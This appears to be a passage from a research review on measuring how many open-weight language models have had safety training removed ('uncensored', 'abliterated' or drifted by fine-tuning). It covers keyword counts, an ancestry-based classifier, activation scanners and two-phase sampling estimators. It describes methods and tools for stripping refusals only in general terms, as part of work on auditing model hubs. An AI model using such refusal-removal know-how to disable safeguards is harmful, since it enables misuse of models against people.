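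Labels can also mislead users about which of two models is more likely to refuse. The official version of the DeepSeek model had a compliance rate of 41%, compared with 35% for an "abliterated" model based on Llama that was advertised as having no refusals.

### From 17,727 search results to 3,471 models

A larger count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company used 55 search terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific makers had published. This produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then classified each one as an original uncensored model, a repackaged copy, a merge of several models, a malicious dataset or a false match.

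The classifier rejected 30.3% of the candidates as irrelevant and kept 12,360. Sokhansanj's study had no comparable step, so its list may contain a similar proportion of false matches, although the two studies used different search terms.

10a Labs did not compare the classifier's decisions with human ones, so its precision and recall are unknown. Precision is the share of the kept repositories that truly belong, and recall is the share of those that belong which the classifier kept. The true number among the candidates is:

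(precision × 12,360) + (share of rejected candidates that belonged × 5,367)

If 80% of the kept repositories belonged in the count and every rejection were correct, the true number would be about 9,900. If all the kept repositories belonged but a fifth of the rejections were mistakes, it would be about 13,400. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen kept and rejected repositories by hand would narrow this range considerably, but it would not account for uncensored models that the search never returned.

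Putting repositories in the wrong category also matters. If 5% of the repositories labelled as copies were really originals, the number of originals would rise by about 400, or 12%, while the total stayed the same.

Even if every label is correct, the answer to "how many uncensored models are there?" depends on what counts as one.

| What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|
| Any repository the classifier kept | 12,360 |
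| A model repository (without the 178 datasets) | 12,182 |
| An original model or a merge | 4,018 |
| An original model | 3,471 |
| An account that published an original | at least 1,055 |

There are about 3.5 times as many repositories (12,360) as originals (3,471), mainly because 8,164 of the repositories are copies. Hub staff who review or remove uploads have to deal with every repository, but researchers studying how often people strip safeguards from models need the number of originals.

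A safety study should probably count the 547 merges as models in their own right, though this is debatable. A merge blends the weights of two or more existing models without new training, but the result can behave differently from all of them. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's tests was a merge, and one of its ingredients, also tested, was less compliant.

### A few accounts make most of the copies

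Three accounts made 52% of the copies that 10a Labs found. The largest, mradermacher, takes requests from the public and had published 2,905. Triangle104 had published 936, and RichardErkhov had published 364 among its more than 26,000 conversions of all kinds. Originals are less concentrated. About 61% of their makers had published just one, although 22 accounts made 31% of them.

Each original had an average of 2.4 copies, but some makers' models were copied far more. The account huihui-ai published 192 originals, from which other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Everyone else's originals averaged about two copies each. Huihui-ai's models therefore make up 5.5% of the originals but 17% of originals and copies combined. A researcher who draws repositories at random would test them three times as often as one who draws only from the originals. If these models comply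 more than most, the estimate will be too high.

Copies also appear in samples under the name of whoever repackaged them. Seven of the 20 models Sokhansanj tested came from mradermacher's page. These are mostly conversions of models by different people, though a reader could mistake them for the work of one prolific maker.

### How quickly the count goes out of date

In November 2025, according to 10a Labs, people began publishing models made with a new free tool that removes refusals automatically. Makers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half. Roughly 44% of the originals in the study date from the last sixth of the period it covers. The number of accounts that had published at least one original grew from about 640 to more than 1,055.

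The tool accounts for only part of the increase. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026, or around 180 of the 338 a month. The other 155 or so a month were made in other ways, which is still well above the earlier average. Some of the increase may also come from models being easier to find, since those made with the same tool tend to carry similar labels that a keyword search picks up.

If the rate merely held after March, makers will have published another 3,000 originals by early December 2026, nearly doubling the total. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, also describes growth, from about 600 "abliterated" models listed on Hugging Face in 2024 to over 6,000. That count covers only one label, so it leaves out models uncensored by other means, and such a listing would normally include copies.

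The total can also fall when copies disappear, even if every original model is still available. After 10a Labs collected its data, Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. The account had held 936 repackaged copies of other makers' models, 7.6% of the 12,360 repositories. It had also hosted one of Sokhansanj's 20 test models, a Qwen model that tied for the highest compliance rate in the preprint, so other teams can no longer download that model from the page the paper names.

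The difference between the two totals, 8,608 and 12,360, is about 3,750 repositories over six months, but it can't be used to measure growth because the studies followed different rules. Sokhansanj's list goes back to 2023, includes role-playing models and excludes datasets, while 10a Labs started in 2024, removed false matches and searched in more languages. A third team, which started from a small set of known examples and followed the links between models, identified about 11,000. Measuring growth would require running one search with the same rules at two dates, or sorting one study's results by publication date, as 10a Labs did.

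### Dividing the count by the size of the hub

Hugging Face had more than 2 million models when Sokhansanj collected the data, so the 8,608 advertised as uncensored were about 0.4% of the total. This percentage is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unsafe models, because some unsafe models are not labelled and some labels are misleading.

Suppose that m of the N models in a population match the search terms. Let q be the share of matching models that depart from their parents, and u the share of the other models that do. Then prevalence is:

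P = (m/N) × q + (1 − m/N) × u

Here m/N is 0.43%, which equals P if every matching model departs and no other model does. P falls to about 0.2% if only half the matching models depart, and rises to about 2.4% if all of them do along with 2% of the others, so 0.43% is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Because 99.6% of the models fall outside the search, P depends almost entirely on u, which a keyword search doesn't measure.

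q is probably below 1, for three reasons. Some matches are false positives, such as the role-playing models that still refuse. Some attempts to remove refusals largely fail. Some uncensored models started from a pretrained model, so they had few refusals to remove.

There is also good reason to think u is above zero. Qi and colleagues showed that harmless training can weaken refusals, and an uploader who had done this by accident would have no reason to write "uncensored" on the page. The 12 popular fine-tunes from the previous section are a small check on this. Five of them were more toxic than their parents by over one percentage point, but only one of the five, chat_uncensored, has any of Sokhansanj's terms in its name. The only other model of the 12 with a matching name is the "abliterated" Gemma-2, whose toxicity barely rose. However, this check measures toxicity rather than compliance,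 and the other four more toxic models may have a matching word in their tags or model cards.

The denominator also has problems. Sokhansanj removed models that don't generate text from the 8,608 but not from the 2 million, which also includes parent models and copies. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports more than 50,000 text-to-image models on Hugging Face. A population of fine-tunes would be much smaller than 2 million. Laufer and colleagues recorded 191,072 when the hub was nearly as large.

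The numerator should also change, from repositories to originals. At 89 a month, makers would have published roughly 1,800 originals between January 2024 and Sokhansanj's cutoff. Dividing each of the two numerators by each of the two denominators gives four percentages.

| | Share of 2 million models | Share of 191,072 recorded fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| 8,608 repositories | 0.43% | 4.5% |
| About 1,800 originals | 0.09% | 0.9% |

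The largest share is 50 times the smallest, yet each looks like a reasonable answer to "what share of models are uncensored?" The 4.5% is the least defensible, because its numerator includes thousands of copies and its denominator excludes them. The 0.9% is the closest to a like-for-like comparison because it compares originals with fine-tunes, but its denominator still includes image models and leaves out fine-tunes with no recorded parent. It is also based on how people advertise the models, with no test of how the models behave.

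A keyword search works better as a list to sample from than as a measurement. It finds models that are very likely to answer harmful requests, which would be rare in a random sample of the hub, and a researcher could estimate q by sampling at random from the results. The main weakness is that a model's chance of inclusion depends on whether its maker believes it is unsafe and says so. Makers could also switch to another word if a hub began removing models labelled "uncensored", and a search for the old terms would then show a decline that hadn't happened.

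### Counts from other hubs

A count from one hub may not hold for another. Hawkins and colleagues looked for deepfake models, which are image generators further trained on photographs of a particular real person. They found almost 35,000 that anyone could download. The overwhelming majority were on Civitai, a hub popular with makers of image models, so a search of Hugging Face alone would have missed nearly all of them. Part of the difference is that these models are easier to find on Civitai, because makers can give them a "Celebrity" tag that has no equivalent on Hugging Face. The researchers judged the models by their tags, names and descriptions and, for ethical reasons, generated no images, so this too is a count of what makers advertise. Sokhansanj saw no evidence that other hubs differ in which models are popular or how concentrated the providers are, and that may be right for text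 models. But people also get text models from places other than Hugging Face. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, in their documentation, and only 14% mentioned a direct download from Hugging Face.

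## Inferring safety from a model's ancestry

A keyword search misses uncensored models whose makers don't advertise them as such. Some of those makers still name the parent model or training data, and either can be a clue to how the model behaves. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used such clues to classify 17,104 models on Hugging Face and flagged 11,598 as uncensored.

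They had ruled out testing every model because installation alone would take one machine over 13 years. By their count, Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models in June 2024, and each takes at least ten minutes to install.

One example from Lin and colleagues is ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. Its page has no information on whether the model refuses harmful requests, but lists a dataset of harmful content, toxic-dpo-v0.1, among its training data. They inferred from this that the model was probably uncensored. When they later tested it, it answered 51 of 55 harmful prompts.

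### How the system labels a model

The system, UFinder, works on a graph of models and datasets. A link runs from each model or dataset to anything made from it, for instance by fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model, or by using a model to write new training data. The researchers took these links from the models' pages and settings files.

They then labelled part of the graph, marking 1,218 models as uncensored because a directory listed them that way or their makers had tagged them "Uncensored". They marked another 1,218 as censored, choosing models that came from companies or other organisations and had descriptions mentioning safety training. They also labelled 171 datasets, of which 50 contained harmful material, 39 had been filtered to remove refusals and similar content, and 82 had been moderated for safety.

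To label everything else, UFinder converts the text about each point into a list of 4,096 numbers that roughly captures its meaning. It then mixes each point's numbers with those of its neighbours:

h′_v = sum, over v and its neighbours u, of α_vu × W × h_u

Here h_u is the list of numbers for point u, W is a grid of numbers learned in training, and α_vu is a learned weight for how much u influences v. A model trained on a toxic dataset therefore gets numbers that partly reflect that dataset. A last step turns the model's numbers into a probability that it is uncensored, and UFinder flags the model if that probability exceeds one half. Training adjusts all the learned numbers until the predictions match the labels on the training examples.

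### Accuracy on the labelled models

Lin and colleagues tested UFinder by five-fold cross-validation. They split the labelled examples into five parts and tested the system on each part after training it on the other four. UFinder labelled 98.9% of the models correctly, and its precision and recall were both close to that figure. A keyword search labelled 74.2% correctly, and a Llama model that read each page's information labelled 85.4% correctly.

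These figures measure agreement with models' descriptions, not with their behaviour. The labels came from tags and descriptions, and the same descriptions are part of UFinder's input. The comparison was also easy, since it was between models advertised as uncensored and models from organisations that advertise their safety training. A hobbyist's fine-tune with two lines of documentation is much harder to classify, and nobody knows the right label for it without running it.

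It is also unclear how much ancestry contributes to UFinder's accuracy, because the paper has no results for a version trained on the text alone. A simpler method that only passes labels along the links was right 87.0% of the time, and removing all the datasets from the graph lowered UFinder's accuracy by just half a percentage point.

UFinder wrongly flagged Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, whose page carries a warning about unpredictable outputs. It missed OrpoLlama-3-8B-instruct-uncensored, despite the name, because the page had no description and did not name a parent model.

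An error rate of about 1% would also matter more across a whole hub than in a test where half the models are uncensored. If UFinder wrongly flagged 1% of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues recorded, there would be about 18,600 false flags, which is more than the total number of models it flagged in this study.

### What 84 out of 84 establishes

Lin and colleagues ran some of the models. They gave each one 55 harmful prompts in 11 categories and counted a response as an answer if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases. Two language models also scored the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Lin and colleagues report that all 84 flagged models in this test were uncensored.

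If a share p of the models UFinder flags were uncensored, the chance of confirming all 84 models in a random sample would be p⁸⁴, which is 5% when p is 0.965. So UFinder's precision is at least about 96%, with 95% confidence.

That calculation assumes that all 84 flagged models were sampled at random, but the researchers drew only 48 of them that way, 12 for each of four ways of making a model. They then added the models these came from, so the other 36 must be parents. With only the 48 random ones, the lower bound on precision drops to 94%. It drops further because compressed copies make up three quarters of all flagged models but only a quarter of those 48. If all the mistakes were among the copies, precision could be as low as 84%, but this is unlikely because a compressed copy normally behaves like the model it copies.

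A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't state how many prompts a model had to answer to be "confirmed" as uncensored. The 84 flagged models answered 69% of the prompts on average, and one of them, a merge called Konstanta-7B, answered 58%. Some of these models, like some of Sokhansanj's 20, would not be confirmed under a strict enough threshold.

The main limitation is that precision describes only the flagged models. UFinder left 5,506 models in the graph unflagged, and hundreds of thousands more on the hub were never in the graph. Lin and colleagues tested some unflagged models, 22 according to the text, although the published percentages fit 28. But these were parents of flagged models, chosen for comparison. They answered 23% of the harmful prompts on average, and the paper doesn't give the share of these models that answered most of the prompts. Without a random sample of unflagged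 models, the results can't be used to estimate how many of those are unsafe.

This problem is familiar in medicine, where doctors often follow up only the patients who test positive. If nobody checks those who test negative, the rate of disease among them is "not identifiable without additional assumptions" (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2014, *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence*).

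### Why 68% is not a prevalence

The 11,598 flagged models are 68% of the 17,104 in the graph, but the graph was not a random sample. Searches for 15 terms such as "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd" supplied 15,732 of the models, or 92%. The rest came from searches for well-known model names, from the directory of uncensored models and from applications that seemed to use such models. The 68% is best read as the share of search results that remained after a check. It is close to the 70% that remained after 10a Labs checked its list, which came from similar searches.

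The flagged models also include many that never had safeguards, because Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, whatever its history. The most downloaded flagged model, at almost 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model with no safety training. The ten most downloaded include four other pretrained models, GPT-J-6B and three sizes of GPT-Neo. Together these five models account for about 28% of all downloads of flagged models.

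None of the five is a fine-tune, so none has a parent model to depart from. Fine-tunes of these models can be misleading too. For example, the developers of Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9 fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.1 on data from which they had removed refusals. The resulting model may well answer harmful requests, but that would not show that fine-tuning removed safety training, because its parent had none.

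The tests by Lin and colleagues give a rough idea of which flagged models had lost something, because they compared models with their parents.

| How the makers produced the model | Flagged models | Prompts answered | Prompts answered by parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 78% | 21% |
| Direct editing of the weights ("abliterated") | 548 | 68% | 13% |
| Merging | 744 | 66% | 62% |
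| Compression | 8,647 | 68% | 72% |

Fine-tuned and edited models answered far more unsafe requests than their parents. Merged and compressed models hardly differed from their parents, because most of those parents were already uncensored. So at most about 2,200 of the flagged models (19%) are fine-tuned or edited, the two groups that had clearly lost safeguards on average. Copies make up an even larger share of the flagged models than of 10a Labs' count.

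Models that never refused belong in a count of downloadable models that will help with a crime, but a study of how fine-tuning affects safety has to count them separately.

UFinder can use ancestry to flag a fine-tune of an uncensored model even if it behaves just like its parent, which a comparison of the two would miss. But ancestry doesn't show whether fine-tuning itself made a model less safe. The Llama model that Qi and colleagues trained on Alpaca had weaker refusals afterwards, even though its parent was safe and the dataset was harmless. Nothing in its ancestry would lead UFinder to flag it.

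### The two-phase estimator

A cheap and imperfect screen can still support a sound estimate of prevalence if researchers also test some of the models it doesn't flag. In the first phase they run the screen on every model in the population. In the second they draw random samples from both the flagged and the unflagged models and test them properly. Prevalence is then:

P = f × a + (1 − f) × b

where f is the share of models flagged, a is the unsafe share among flagged models and b is the unsafe share among the rest. This is the same split that showed why a keyword count can't give a prevalence, but here the researchers measure both groups. "Unsafe" can mean a departure from the parent or failure against a fixed standard, as long as both samples use the same rule.

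Suppose the screen flags 1% of models, and that 97% of flagged models and 5% of unflagged models are unsafe. Then P is 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.9%. Although the screen is almost always right when it flags a model, it misses 84% of the unsafe ones. The next table varies b and keeps the other two values fixed.

| Unsafe share among unflagged models (b) | Prevalence (P) | Unsafe models the screen misses |
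|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 51% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 91% |

The estimate barely depends on a. If a were 84% and not 97%, P would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas raising b from 5% to 6% adds a whole point. The same imbalance appears in the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one pair of samples to another:

standard error of P = √( f² × a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − f)² × b(1 − b)/n₂ )

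Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged models tested. With 100 of each, the standard error is 2.2 points, nearly all of it from the unflagged group. Lin and colleagues ran their random tests on flagged models, which made sense for checking their system, but an estimate of prevalence would improve more from testing unflagged ones. If 100 random unflagged models all proved safe, b would be below 3% with 95% confidence, and P below 4%.

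Psychiatrists have long used this design. In *Psychiatric morbidity among resident doctors in a tertiary hospital in Nigeria*, Salihu, Makanjuola and colleagues (2024) gave 176 trainee doctors a short questionnaire, which flagged 51 of them. The researchers then held diagnostic interviews with all 51 and a random tenth of the others, and diagnosed 36 people, or 20.5% of the 176. Because each person interviewed from the unflagged group represented about ten, weighting the results raised the estimate to 35.2%.

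Judging by the published figures, only three of the 36 diagnoses came from the unflagged group, yet those three added almost 15 points to the result. One more or one fewer would have moved it by over five points. A two-phase estimate can be unbiased but very imprecise if the second phase includes too few unflagged cases.

Testing mostly flagged cases also makes a screen look better at finding problems than it is. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study of this effect, includes an invented example in which a scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal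 scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan caught about 57% of all the cancers.

### Scanning a model's internals

Another kind of first-phase screen looks inside the model and needs no documentation. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. The scanner uses 16 pairs of similarly worded prompts on each of three themes. Each pair has one harmful prompt and one harmless one, such as a question about building a bomb at home and one about building a birdhouse.

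A model with safety training usually has clearly different activations for the two kinds of prompt. The scanner finds the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, places every prompt along it and calculates:

separation = (mean for harmful prompts − mean for harmless prompts) ÷ pooled standard deviation

A model passes if the result is above 3.5. A result below 2 suggests the model has no safety training, and anything in between is a warning. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model on a data-centre graphics processor, so a single processor could scan all 191,072 fine-tunes that Laufer and colleagues recorded in one to three months, not counting download time.

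Messenger tried it on 14 models and gave each one 20 harmful prompts. On the harmful-content theme, all six models that scored below 3.5 had compliance rates of at least 75%. Of the eight that scored above 3.5, six had rates between 5% and 57%, but the other two, both uncensored, had rates of 97% and 100%. In the notation of the two-phase estimator, a was 6 out of 6 and b was 2 out of 8.

These rates can't be used as estimates for a whole hub. Messenger chose the 14 models to cover different types, set the thresholds on those same models, and states that the paper does not estimate error rates in the wider population. In a fairer test, Messenger classified each model using thresholds recalculated from the other 13. This classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%, Wilson interval 45% to 88%).

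Two of the scanner's four errors arguably shouldn't count as errors. One was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official chat model that the scanner rated as having no safety training. Its compliance rate was 95%, so the warning was reasonable. Both pretrained models in the set also scored below 2. Those scores are correct, but they mean that the scan, like UFinder, can't distinguish models that lost their safeguards from models that never had any.

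A second mode of the scanner addresses this by comparing a model with its parent. It flags the model if the direction between harmful and harmless prompts has a similarity below 0.8 to the parent's, or if the separation has changed by more than 20%. Messenger reports that this catches one of the two missed models, an edited version of Google's Gemma, because the similarity fell below 0.8 in most of the layers tested. However, the average similarity across all the layers tested was 0.83 and the separation changed by about 15%, both within the limits.

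An independent test with more models was less favourable. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) ran both modes on 57 uncensored models and a comparison group of ordinary fine-tunes and merges. Hurtado also built a screen that combines two measurements: how far the gap between harmful and harmless prompts has shrunk relative to the parent, and how strongly the weight changes concentrate in a single pattern.

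| Screen | Uncensored models flagged | Ordinary models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger's scan, without the parent | 35% | 6% |
| Messenger's scan, compared with the parent | 42% | 20% |
| Hurtado's combined screen | 90% | 11% |

The thresholds for the combined screen came from model families other than the one being tested. With only 37 ordinary models, the true value behind the 11% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

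If those rates held on a hub, the combined screen would be useful even though most of its flags would be wrong. Among 1,000 fine-tunes, 50 of them unsafe, the screen would flag 45 unsafe models and about 105 safe ones, so only 30% of the flagged models would be unsafe. But only five of the 850 unflagged models would be unsafe, which makes b about 0.6%. With 200 tests split between the two groups in the best proportion, the standard error of P would be 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 for 200 models drawn at random. The earlier screen, with 97% precision and a b of 5%, would give almost no improvement over random sampling.

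Hurtado's test doesn't establish that the rates would hold. All 57 uncensored models came from makers who had set out to weaken refusals, and Hurtado left out 14 models that still refused. The test therefore has no detection rate for models that lost refusals by accident, which may differ internally. One of the models that Messenger's scanner missed, an uncensored fine-tune called DarkIdol, had nearly normal activations and still complied with almost everything. The combined screen also requires a trustworthy copy of the right parent, so it can't be used on fine-tunes whose uploaders never recorded the parent.

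## Fine-tunes made for ordinary work

Keyword searches and ancestry are least informative about fine-tunes made for ordinary work, such as answering medical questions, because any loss of safeguards is probably accidental. Several studies have instead tested these fine-tunes alongside their parent models.

Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*. These included medical and legal fine-tunes already in wide use, and fine-tunes of open models made under known conditions, together with their parents. The researchers used both general safety benchmarks and ones specific to a professional field. Harmless fine-tuning produced large changes in both directions, and models "frequently improve on some instruments while degrading on others". Khan and colleagues conclude that testing only parent models, as current governance tends to do, isn't enough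 to manage the risks of their fine-tunes.

This is better evidence that fine-tuning changes safety than of how many uploaded models have changed. If the public models were the widely used ones, obscure uploads were unlikely to be selected. A percentage of all 100 models would also mix fine-tunes that people uploaded for their own purposes with parent models and models made for an experiment.

Smaller comparisons of public medical fine-tunes also found some safer than their parent models and others less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parent models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The result for MedGemma depended on the model's size. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, two II-Medical fine-tunes scored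 below the Qwen3 models they came from, with 4.50 against 5.60 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 4.85 against 6.40 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Testing a single fine-tune is therefore not enough to show whether medical fine-tuning generally makes models safer.

### What disagreement does to a prevalence figure

Prevalence requires a yes or no for each model. If a fine-tune does worse than its parent on one benchmark and better on another, the researcher needs a rule for combining the two results. Let P_A be the share of fine-tunes that do worse on benchmark A, P_B the share that do worse on benchmark B, and P_both the share that do worse on both. The share that do worse on at least one is:

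P_either = P_A + P_B − P_both

Suppose 40% of fine-tunes do worse on each of two benchmarks. If the same models do worse on both, then the share that do worse on at least one (P_either) and the share that do worse on both (P_both) are each 40%. If no model does worse on both, P_either is 80% and P_both is zero. Adding a third benchmark can only raise the share that do worse on at least one and lower the share that do worse on all of them. A study that counts any decline will therefore tend to report a higher prevalence the more benchmarks it runs.

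The public fine-tunes tested in *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) show how much the selection rule can matter. The researchers started with four small parent models that had about 2,700 tagged derivatives on Hugging Face. A keyword filter cut these to about 1,300. A language model then scored each model card on whether it documented the task, training method, dataset and safety. The researchers read the highest-scoring cards and picked a few varied models per parent, including some made to be unsafe. They kept two families for the main tests, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They describe the selection as biased towards documented fine-tunes "rather than a uniform random HF sample".

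They compared each model with the official chat version, using five benchmarks of harmful requests, five of cyber misuse and three of harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. The table gives the change in score for the 11 fine-tunes, in percentage points. A minus sign always means a worse result, which in the last column is more refusals of harmless requests.

| Fine-tune | Parent | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests |
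|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Llama | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| Abliterated | Llama | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| code-instruct | Llama | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Llama | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
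| DynaGuard-1.7B | Qwen | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

Five of the 11 fine-tunes became safer on either harmful requests or cyber misuse and less safe on the other. The share that became "less safe" could range from about a third to four fifths, depending on how those five are counted.

| A fine-tune counts as less safe if its score fell on | Fine-tunes | Share |
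|---|---|---|
| both harmful requests and cyber misuse | 4 | 36% |
| cyber misuse | 5 | 45% |
| the average of the two | 7 | 64% |
| harmful requests | 8 | 73% |
| at least one of the two | 9 | 82% |

Many of these changes are small. If only falls of more than five points were included, every rule in the table would give a count of two or three models.

Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 points on harmful requests, more than any other model, but lost 29.7 points on harmless ones (last column of the first table), because it refuses more requests of both kinds. A hospital that needs a model to discuss drug doses might reasonably call that a failure, but a prevalence figure based only on harmful requests would show an improvement.

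The models' names are again poor predictors of how far their scores fell. On harmful requests, "Abliterated" lost 1.9 points and hh_harmful lost 2.7, while Sushi-Coder, apparently made for programming, lost 13.5.

Han and Takahashi also published averages for each family, but the Llama averages need a correction because one of the eight models they cover is the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which is not a fine-tune. Leaving it out reduces the average loss on harmful requests from 4.9 points to 3.1, and on cyber misuse from 4.8 to 0.6. Aegis-SFT-DPO may be a similar case. Its losses are close to the pretrained model's 17.5 and 34.5 points, as one would expect if its maker had started from the pretrained version.

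### Fine-tunes made in experiments

It is often hard to tell why a public fine-tune's safety changed. The cause may be the dataset or an earlier fine-tune in the chain, or the model's page may name the wrong parent. Researchers who train the models themselves know the parent, the data and the settings, and can change one at a time.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing losses of safety, in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. To demonstrate it, they trained four chat models on up to five kinds of harmless data, using the same settings and a single pass over the data each time. They averaged each model's refusal rate over seven benchmarks of harmful requests. The table shows each parent model's average refusal rate and the change, in percentage points, after each kind of training. "General instructions"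 refers to Dolly, the dataset from the toxicity experiments.

| Parent | Parent's refusal rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

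Fifteen of the 16 fine-tunes refused less than their parents. That count includes Qwen's fall of 0.3 points after training on code, which is too small to mean much. Twelve fine-tunes would count as departures at a threshold of five points, and 10 at a threshold of 20 points.

Training on maths did little damage to any parent model, while training on general instructions did a lot to all four. The effect of code depended on the parent. The same data barely affected Qwen but cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 78.1% to 13.6%. So knowing that a model was fine-tuned on code is not enough to predict whether it has departed.

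Averaging over seven benchmarks hides large disagreements here as well. The medical version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 22.1% of those in AdvBench. In a separate case study, the same team trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and that model refused 57.5% of HarmBench requests and 81.5% of AdvBench requests. Because the order reversed, researchers cannot treat AdvBench as simply the harder test and convert scores from one benchmark to the other. The second model's refusal rates had fallen by 29.5 and 14.5 points respectively, so under a 20-point threshold it counts as departing from its parent on HarmBench but not on AdvBench.

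General benchmarks can also miss the failures that matter most in a particular job. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that tested for unlawful discrimination in lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by a trait such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. They also report that refusals on these prompts fell to zero, though the parent model had refused only 8.3%. All the published percentages for this test fit a set of 24 prompts. If there were 24, refusals fell from two to none, while biased justifications rose from 16 to 23.

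The language of the training data matters too. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English and translated them into eight other languages, from Chinese to Irish. They trained six small chat models on each language version, with three repeats at each of two training lengths, which produced 324 fine-tunes. Adding 27 extra variants and the six parents brought the total to 357 models. They gave each fine-tune 440 unsafe requests in English, and repeated them in its training language if that wasn't English.

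Gemma-3-1B's rate of compliance with unsafe requests rose sharply after training in every language except Irish, and often doubled. Qwen3-0.6B's rate fell in every language except Chinese, but it also answered fewer harmless requests after training, so it may have become worse at answering any request. The larger Gemma-3-4B's compliance with unsafe English requests barely changed after training in English and generally fell after training in other languages. But the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many unsafe Portuguese requests as its parent did.

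An English-only test would miss that last change, which is a problem for most estimates from a hub. The 12 popular fine-tunes in the toxicity study included models for Chinese, German, Italian and Japanese, but all of them were tested with English prompts. Testing every model in its own language would be better. Comparisons between languages would still need some care, because parent models usually complied less in other languages than in English, so a fourfold rise can start from a low rate.

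The results of such experiments also depend on the settings researchers choose. Hawkins and colleagues used strong training settings so that the models would change enough to study, although they saw changes with gentler ones too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that even trivial changes to the training setup can alter the safety results. The contents of a dataset can matter as much as its subject. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained chat models on 5,000 message pairs from a booking service's customer support. The average share of clear refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages still contained personal information.

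### Combining experiments with hub data

SafeTune's 15 out of 16 does not imply a prevalence of 94%, because the researchers decided how many maths, code and medical fine-tunes to make, and there is no reason to think that people upload them in the same proportions. In principle, one could estimate prevalence by combining the experimental results with data on what people upload.

Sort every fine-tune in the population into a recipe, so that each belongs to exactly one. A recipe covers whatever affects safety, such as the parent, the kind of data, the language and the training settings. Let q_r be the share of uploads made with recipe r, and p_r the share of those that depart from their parents. Then:

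P = the sum over all recipes r of q_r × p_r

Experiments can suggest values for p_r, and records from the hub can suggest values for q_r. In this illustration, the recipe is the kind of data, and a fine-tune in SafeTune counts as a departure if its refusal rate fell by more than 10 points. The last two columns show invented hubs.

| Training data | Departures in SafeTune | p_r | q_r on a hub with mostly maths models | q_r on a hub with mostly general chat models |
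|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0 of 4 | 0% | 70% | 10% |
| Code | 3 of 4 | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| General instructions | 4 of 4 | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Medical | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Legal | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
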